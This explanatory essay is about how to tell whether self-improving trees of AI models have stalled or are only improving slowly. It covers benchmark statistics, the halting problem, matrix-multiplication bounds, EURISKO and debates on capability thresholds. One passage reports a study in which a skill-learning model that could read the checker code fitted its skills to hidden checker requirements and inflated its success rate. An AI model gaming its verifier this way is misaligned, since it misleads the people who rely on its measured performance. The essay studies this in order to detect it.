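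Another easy comparison is with a few lines of advice from a person. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) examined Trace2Skill, a system that revises written instructions based on experience. On five of seven benchmarks, the revised instructions did no better than the short human-written version the system started from. A tree that does worse than a person's advice has made only modest discoveries so far, though it isn't necessarily stuck.

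Researchers also need to decide in advance which tasks count as new. *CORTEX* (2026), a proposal for storing procedures that a system has verified, requires anyone who claims that the system is becoming more general to name the range of tasks, the cost and the acceptable rate of error. Otherwise people can call whichever tasks improved "new" after seeing the results.

### An invented example

Suppose a tree solves 40% of familiar tasks and 38% of new ones. It then revises its methods, and researchers test it again. The table gives two possible results. All the numbers are invented.

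| | Old methods | Revised methods, first case | Revised methods, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| New tasks | 38% | 39% | 51% |

A tree that has found something general and one that has only tuned its methods to the tasks it practised on would do equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, a rise from 38% to 39% suggests tuning, while a rise to 51% suggests something general. If the score then falls from 51% to 40% when researchers replace the store with a neutral text, the stored methods account for about 11 points of the 13-point rise.

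How convincing a rise is depends on the number of tasks. With 1,000 new tasks for each set of methods, chance typically moves the difference by about two points, so a rise of 13 points is convincing, but a rise of one point could easily be due to chance. With 100 tasks for each, chance typically moves the difference by about seven points, and even a rise of 13 would be doubtful.

Real systems have produced results much like the first case. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested three ways for agents with frozen models to learn from failed tasks without outside feedback. The agents could often solve a failed task on a second try, but they rarely got better at unseen tasks, even after practising on a series of 800. Sometimes they drew the wrong lesson. One agent turned the advice to go back before a new search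 into a rule to always go back from a results page. Bad lessons were only part of the problem, though. Even when the researchers kept only lessons they had verified by hand, in four of five cases the agents did no better on unseen tasks than they did with no lessons.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. They let models revise their harnesses on 45 of the Terminal-Bench tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average success rate of three models was 63.2% both before and after the revisions.

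### A second round of invention

The example so far tests only whether the tree has found a general method. To test whether it has become better at inventing methods, researchers could start two copies of the tree on a third family of tasks, one using the old procedure for inventing methods and the other using the revised one. Both copies would have the same members and budget, and neither would keep task-specific methods from earlier rounds.

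Suppose both copies start at 30%. After practice, the copy with the old procedure reaches 36% and the copy with the revised procedure reaches 45%. The revised procedure led to a gain of 15 points, compared with six for the old one, so the tree has learned something about finding methods. Researchers could then let the tree revise its procedure again and repeat the comparison on another new family of similar difficulty.

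Zhang and colleagues used a measure called improvement@k, which fits this test well. A fixed improver produces up to k new versions of a program, and improvement@k is how much the version that scores best on validation tasks gains over the starting program on separate test tasks. Their experienced hyperagents scored far higher than inexperienced ones, though part of that gain may have come from fixing the format of the starting program's answers. A fairer comparison would start from a program that already formats its answers correctly.

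### How a stuck tree could pass

A tree might recall a method that its members already knew. Every strong language model's training data includes Karatsuba's method, so a tree of such models shows very little by producing it. Wang and colleagues guarded against one form of recall by switching off a component that looked up ready-made harnesses for the test. Removing what a model remembers is much harder. Researchers could invent tasks with unfamiliar rules, or use models trained only on old texts. Finding Karatsuba's method would be a fair test for a model trained only on texts from before 1960, though the model would have much less to learn from.

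Mitra and Saluja's main experiment shows how easily people can supply the method by accident. A larger model wrote notes to help a small one make customer-service decisions, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first. The small model was right 70.3% of the time without notes and 80.9% of the time with notes from a writer that had seen its mistakes. Notes from a writer that used the same process but saw no mistakes raised its score to 76.8%, which was about 60% of the full improvement. All of this second writer's gain came from one task, and its instructions stated the rule for that task.

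The notes also came from a stronger model, which is another way to get a false result. If stronger members replace weaker ones, a tree will do better even with its old methods. Each round of distillation is supposed to produce stronger members, so researchers need to compare the old and revised methods using members from the same round.

Extra computation can also look like a better method. If one attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time, five independent attempts with a perfect checker will succeed 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues allowed five rounds of either repeated attempts or revisions to the harness. With tests available to identify correct solutions, repeated attempts raised average success from 67.6% to 82.0%, while the revised harnesses reached only 69.7%. The comparison copy in the test should therefore spend its budget in the best simple way available, which will often mean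 repeated attempts.

A system that sees how researchers score it may learn to satisfy the scorer. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programs that control simulated robots. One model carried out the tasks, while another, the learner, built a library of skills from the results. In one condition the learner could read the code that checked whether an attempt had succeeded, and in the other it saw only the result of that check.

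For some tasks, this code required things that weren't in the instructions. In one case, the robot had to press a blue button exactly twice, between two groups of presses on a red button. On 16 tasks with mismatches like this, libraries from the learner that had read the code succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 27.8% for libraries from the other learner. When Huang and colleagues judged the same attempts by criteria that matched the instructions, the advantage disappeared, with scores of 45.0% and 47.2%. The researchers wrote the new criteria themselves, and other people might choose different ones, but judging the same work by a second standard is a simple way to catch this problem.

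The last danger is that a method may look good by luck. Mitra and Saluja screened single lessons for a tool-use benchmark, and the only one that passed seemed to add 4.9 points, but its effect on unseen tasks was −0.3. When a tree tries thousands of methods, some will always look good by chance, so the tasks used to pick a method can't also be used to prove that it works.

### How a tree above the threshold could fail

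A universal tree that succeeds by brute force would show no sign of better methods, so researchers would have to look at its results over a wide range of budgets. If the tree keeps solving harder problems as its budget grows, it may be universal even though its methods never change.

Some methods help only with large tasks. Suppose the obvious way of multiplying takes one step for each one-digit product, and Karatsuba's method takes ten because of its extra bookkeeping. The number ten is invented, but any real version of the method requires some extra bookkeeping.

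| Digits in each number | Obvious method | Karatsuba's method |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,096 steps | 7,290 steps |
| 256 | 65,536 steps | 65,610 steps |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 steps | 590,490 steps |

Researchers who tested only 64-digit numbers would reject a major discovery in arithmetic, because its advantage appears only with larger numbers. They can reduce this risk by including tasks of several sizes and checking whether the advantage grows with size.

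Wang and colleagues saw something similar outside arithmetic. Revising the harness didn't help on Terminal-Bench, where models already did well with a minimal setup, but it helped a lot on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. With the same budget of actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 out of 100 when it could refine only its play, and 77.5 when it could also write itself new tools, skills and notes. Some of the tools compared successive frames of a game or marked routes. However, the model developed a separate harness for each game and got detailed feedback from the game, so the result doesn't show that it found general methods.

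A test can also fail because the tree has poor material to learn from. Zhao and colleagues found that agents got better at unseen tasks when they learned from their successes, which show a complete procedure that works. Practice tasks should therefore be easy enough for the tree to solve some of them. A faulty scorer can hide progress as well. Reviewers for Mitra and Saluja judged 146 of 240 items in the tool-use test clearly defective, and nearly all of these would have marked some correct responses wrong.

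### Whether there is a sharp line to find

Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, has argued that computation has only one transition, to universality, after which the complexity of any single part no longer limits the whole system. He saw no evidence for a further jump at some much higher level of intelligence, though he agreed that nobody could rule one out. Part of his evidence was that chief executives seem to score only about one standard deviation above average on intelligence tests, which suggests that more intelligence soon stops helping. Another participant in the discussion replied that people may all be so close together on the full scale of possible planning ability that comparing them shows little.

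If Barak is right that there is only one universality threshold, a tree of patient clerks has already crossed it. That would remove one reason to expect a tree to get stuck, but it wouldn't show how the tree finds the right program to run. Trees could still differ enormously in how well they find methods, and the test would measure that difference of degree.

In a conversation with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave a different reason to expect few sharp thresholds in the effects of AI. He argued that people will make up for whatever AI systems can't yet do. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for humans because nobody was there to make up for what they couldn't do. In his view, humans would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had already had a culture to learn from.

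This argument is about AI's impact, which human help would make smoother, and the test deliberately removes that help. In ordinary use, people would supply the methods that a tree couldn't find, as the researchers did when they wrote worked examples for DOLORES, so the tree might seem to improve steadily as it crossed the threshold. It would make sense to record how much help people give with each new kind of task, because a tree above the threshold should eventually need none.

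Ngo was answering Yudkowsky, who had just suggested that systems often contain thresholds as well as smooth parts, and that the history of AI will probably include some strange ones. Yudkowsky said that something like Ngo's point was part of why he expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it could bypass human economies entirely. In a later exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the first nuclear reactor as an example of a threshold. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, yet earlier nuclear systems had produced hardly any power. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people build AI to be useful, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Christiano does believe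 in a universality threshold, but he expects AI to cross it well before AI transforms the world.

As with the reactor, the threshold could be sharp without producing a visible jump. Suppose that a tree finds 100 new methods in its first round, and that each method leads on average to 0.99 more in the next. Each round then finds fewer methods than the last, and the total will level off at about 10,000, however long the tree runs. In a second tree, where each method leads on average to 1.01 more, the total grows without limit. But after ten further rounds the first tree is still finding about 90 methods per round and the second about 110, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

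## How a real stall differs from slow progress

Suppose a consultation tree hasn't found a better method for a month. If it finds one next week, that shows it hadn't stalled. But no finite run without a gain can show that it has stalled, because the next method may just take longer to find.

A run can't establish unlimited progress either. A hundred better methods in a row show that the tree could improve a hundred times, but there may be no 101st improvement. To conclude more, researchers need to know where the gains come from or what blocks them.

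No test can distinguish a real stall from slow progress in every tree, because such a test would solve the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, we can build a tree whose members run it and adopt a better method only if it stops. A test that determined, for every tree, whether it will improve again would therefore also determine whether every program stops.

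Researchers may still be able to settle the matter for a particular tree, just as anyone can see that a program that prints the same word over and over will never stop. Turing's theorem also doesn't apply to a tree with a fixed amount of memory. Such a tree has a finite number of states, so if nothing in it is random, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. This is little help in practice, because even 100 bits of memory allow about 10³⁰ states, and a computer going through a billion per second would need 40 trillion years.

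### Two trees with the same first two rounds

In Harth's model, the ceiling for a tree whose members ask 60 questions each is (1 + *c*)⁶⁰, where *c* is the gain from each answer. With *c* = 0.10, the ceiling is 304. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two trees revise their methods in rounds, and each round raises *c* a little. In the first tree, *c* rises by 0.010, then 0.005, then 0.0025, with the increase halving each round. In the second, *c* rises by 0.01/*k* in round *k*, so the increases are 0.010, 0.005, 0.0033 and so on.

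| Rounds completed | Ceiling when the gains halve | Ceiling when the gains are 0.01/*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 304 | 304 |
| 1 | 524 | 524 |
| 2 | 686 | 686 |
| 3 | 785 | 821 |
| 10 | 897 | 1,473 |
| 100 | 898 | 4,834 |
| 1,000 | 898 | 15,800 |

When each gain is half the previous one, the gains never add up to more than 0.02, so *c* stays below 0.12 and the ceiling never passes about 898. In the other tree, the gains shrink in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, and so does the tree's ceiling, but *c* needs 12,367 rounds to reach 0.20.

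After two rounds, nobody could use the results to tell these trees apart. Ten rounds are enough to do so here, but another tree could gain 0.01/*k* for a thousand rounds before its gains started to halve. The tree that improves without limit also eventually looks stalled, because round 1,000 raises its ceiling by only 0.05%.

The tree whose gains keep halving never stops improving, so strictly speaking it hasn't stalled. But it is still below the universality threshold, because it will never answer a question of difficulty 900.

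Toom and Cook's methods for multiplying whole numbers behave similarly. When the numbers are cut into *k* parts, the work grows as the number of digits raised to the power log(2*k* − 1)/log *k*. This exponent is about 1.58 for two parts, 1.46 for three, 1.28 for ten and 1.15 for a hundred. Using more parts always lowers the exponent, but never below 1, because any method has to read all the digits. Mathematicians know both facts from the formula and could not have learned them from the first few methods alone.

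### How to prove a stall

Christiano's example of a person with a random function in their head shows how a stall can be proved. A member who lives for one day can hear at most 86,400 digits before replying with a 0 or a 1. No tree of such members can work out the reply to a particular string of 86,401 digits. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in that reply.

No member lives long enough to hear the whole string, so every member hears and says the same things in both worlds. The tree therefore gives the same answer in both, and in one of them that answer is wrong. This is true whether the tree has ten members or 2¹⁰⁰, and whatever methods they have invented. On strings this long the tree can only guess, and it will be right half the time on average.

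Researchers who saw such a tree stay at 50% would know that waiting would not improve it. They would also know that its members needed longer lives, since members who lived for two days could handle strings of 172,800 digits.

But the proof requires knowing that the function is random. If the reply were 1 whenever the string contained an odd number of ones, the tree could discover this rule from short strings and apply it to long ones. No finite list of replies can rule out every such pattern. Christiano could say that the function had no pattern because he made up the example. Nobody can say this about an experienced researcher's judgement, so this argument can't prove that a real tree will never reproduce it.

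Christiano wanted research on amplification to produce a matching pair, a way to reach many policies and an obstruction that proves no others can be reached. Nobody has found such a pair for consultation trees that answer questions in general, although there has been one for matrix multiplication since November 2026.

### Plateaus in multiplication

In 1960, Kolmogorov mistook a very long plateau for a limit. After Karatsuba refuted him, mathematicians reduced the work of multiplying *n*-digit whole numbers to about *n* log *n* steps, which they widely believed to be the best possible. In October 2026, an AI model at OpenAI got very slightly below that. Very few people would have predicted this, according to a summary quoted by Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

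With matrices, many researchers made the opposite mistake and expected progress to continue further than it could. The number of steps needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices is about *n* raised to some power, called the exponent. The schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. No method can have one below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Strassen's method uses seven products instead of eight, so doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by seven, which gives an exponent of log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

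The last column below ignores constant factors, which are so important that the recent methods have no practical use so far.

| Method | Exponent | Operations for *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 1 billion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 264 million |
| Record in 2024 | 2.371 | 13 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 5.6 million |
| What many researchers hoped for | 2 | 1 million |

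The record for the matrix multiplication exponent had reached about 2.376 by 1990, and the next 34 years lowered it by less than 0.005. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described that year's record as the end of the line for a method that researchers had relied on for decades, but refinements of the same method had lowered the record slightly further by 2024.

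The big change came in the autumn of 2026, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September and one of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The AI-generated proof started from polynomial multiplication but didn't include an explicit algorithm. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then gave one with an exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4. Both approaches relied on polynomials, so their ending at the same exponent was only weak evidence of a limit.

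Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved that this approach could not be improved further. They listed the steps the argument could use and gave every multiplication problem in it a score, chosen so that those steps can never reduce a problem to one with a lower score. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices scores *n*^(9/4), and *r* separate products of two numbers score *r*, so the steps cannot reduce the matrix problem to fewer than *n*^(9/4) products.

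This score is much like one of Christiano's numerical obstructions. It also shows that a new step can bring the exponent below 9/4 only if it reduces some problem to one with a lower score. An older test for such limits had not detected this one, because it allowed exponents all the way down to 2 for this approach.

In October, Amanov and colleagues could not say whether a different approach might do better. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no algorithm can beat 9/4 by a fixed margin. Such an algorithm would make it possible to shrink certain networks that check whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would make the networks smaller than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately, so the algorithm can't exist.

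A lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm, whereas one good algorithm is enough to prove an upper bound. According to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was more surprised by a proof of any lower bound above 2 on the exponent than by the value 9/4. Kasanmascheff also described a September preprint by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that claimed an exponent of 2. The lower bound rules this out, so people can reject the claim before anyone finds the error.

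The lower bound explains why nobody reached 2, but it doesn't explain why decades of work stalled near 2.37, as Maier suggested it would, because 2.37 is still well above the limit of 9/4. Improvement was possible during those decades, but researchers lacked a method for achieving it. No improvement is possible at 9/4, so if a tree reached that value and then spent a century without lowering it, this would be no evidence either way about whether the tree was stuck.

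### EURISKO, and a dispute over why it stopped

Nobody had a proof of this kind for the early programs that revised their own methods, so people had to guess why the programs stopped improving. In 1976 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built AM, a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM rediscovered many known results, including the fact that every whole number above 1 can be split into primes in only one way, but it eventually stopped making discoveries.

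In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it uncovered. They explained that making heuristics one more field for the program to explore had seemed a simple remedy at the time.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, did this. Its heuristics could revise other heuristics. More than forty years later, the hyperagents' procedure for making changes could similarly revise itself. In 1981 EURISKO easily won a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships, and became the top-ranked player in the United States. The journalist George Johnson reported that it used principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat.

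But people had to prepare the way EURISKO represented concepts for each new field, so it could not go on improving in one field after another without help. Lenat came to think that AM, too, had succeeded mainly because of how it represented concepts. AM wrote them as short programs in LISP, a programming language that resembles mathematical notation, so a small change often gave another meaningful concept. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition will calculate powers if you replace the addition with multiplication. A heuristic such as "look at extreme cases" is much harder to write as a short program, and a random change to a long one usually produces nonsense.

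Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, similarly concluded from Lenat's work that a discovery program needs a close link between the form of its notation and its meaning. On this account, AM's early progress used up an advantage Lenat had built in by choosing LISP, and running the program for longer wouldn't have helped much. If AM had stalled only because it lacked heuristics, a program that could invent them should have kept going.

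EURISKO's difficulties fit the explanation about notation better. But EURISKO also ran on the slow computers of its time, and Lenat's help makes it harder to tell what the program could do alone. To separate these causes, someone would need to change one at a time and see whether progress resumed.

### Tests for a stall

To tell whether a consultation tree has stalled or is only improving slowly, researchers should first make sure that the tasks leave room for improvement. A tree that already solves 98% of a test can't show much progress on it, and some of the remaining questions may have faulty answer keys.

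The easiest change is to increase the tree's budget in large steps. Suppose the tree solves 40% of a set of tasks with 10,000 consultations, 43% with 100,000 and 46% with a million. It is improving slowly, with no sign yet of a limit. If it instead solves 43% with both of the larger budgets, extra members have probably stopped helping, at least with its present methods.

Giving each member more time tests a different explanation. In Harth's model, adding members can't raise the ceiling of 304, but doubling the number of questions each member can ask, from 60 to 120, raises it to about 93,000. If a real tree gained nothing from more members but a great deal from giving each one more time, the original tree would still be stuck, probably because each member could take in too little.

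They can also give the tree one good method from outside. If its results don't change, the lack of that method wasn't the problem. If its results jump once and then stay level, the tree can use methods that it can't find itself, which seems to have been true of DOLORES and its worked examples. The most hopeful result would be if the tree then found further methods without help.

Even then, progress might not last. If each method leads on average to 0.99 more, one method from outside will eventually lead to 99 others, so a tree below the threshold could keep progressing for hundreds of rounds.

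A flat score can also hide progress. If a task has 1,000 steps and fails when any step is wrong, a tree can halve its per-step error rate every month and still score near zero for several months.

| Month | Average errors per 1,000 steps | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25 | 29% |

On a test of 100 tasks, the tree would almost certainly solve none in the first month and probably none or one in the second. Anyone looking only at the scores might give up on the tree just before its scores started to rise. Researchers can avoid this by counting correct steps, giving partial credit and recording how much each solved task costs.

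Matrix multiplication has also had this kind of hidden progress. Using Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 products, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Repeating that method on larger matrices gives an exponent of about 2.79. This was an improvement for one size of matrix, but it did not change the record exponent of 2.371.

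However, hidden progress may never raise the scores. A tree could use fewer and fewer resources on the kinds of tasks it already solves without ever solving a new kind. Researchers should therefore say in advance how they expect the hidden gains to affect later scores. In the example with 1,000 steps, they could predict the third month's score from the error rates in the first two.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small gain

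Many apparent stalls may just be gains too small for the test to detect. Suppose the old version of a tree solves a share *p* of tasks and the new version solves a share *q*. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, each version needs about

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

different tasks. For a rise from 55% to 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,500. A rise from 60% to 61% takes about 38,000. A smaller test might still detect the gain, but would be more likely to miss it.

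Few tests of AI systems are close to this large. Wang and colleagues found no average gain from revised harnesses on Terminal-Bench, but they had only 34 test tasks. If one model attempts 34 tasks once with each harness, a gain must be roughly 27 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Averaging over three models helps somewhat, but the result still can't distinguish a stall from a gain of one or two points.

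Giving both versions the same tasks and looking only at those where the results differ takes fewer tasks than testing each version on a separate set. Suppose only the new version solves 3% of all tasks, and only the old one solves another 2%. The net gain is one percentage point, and about 3,900 tasks are enough to detect it.

Researchers can also compare versions that are many rounds apart. Zhang and colleagues' hyperagents revised an Olympiad grader over 200 rounds, and its accuracy rose by four points, an average of 0.02 points per round. If each version graded a separate set of solutions, detecting the four-point gain would take about 2,400 solutions per set, while detecting a 0.02-point gain would take about 95 million.

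A test that finds no difference can show roughly how fast a tree could be improving at most. If two versions 100 rounds apart are each tested on 38,000 tasks and solve the same share, the true gain over those rounds is probably less than 0.7 points. The tree could still be gaining half a point every 100 rounds, and at that rate it would need another 4,000 rounds to gain 20 points.
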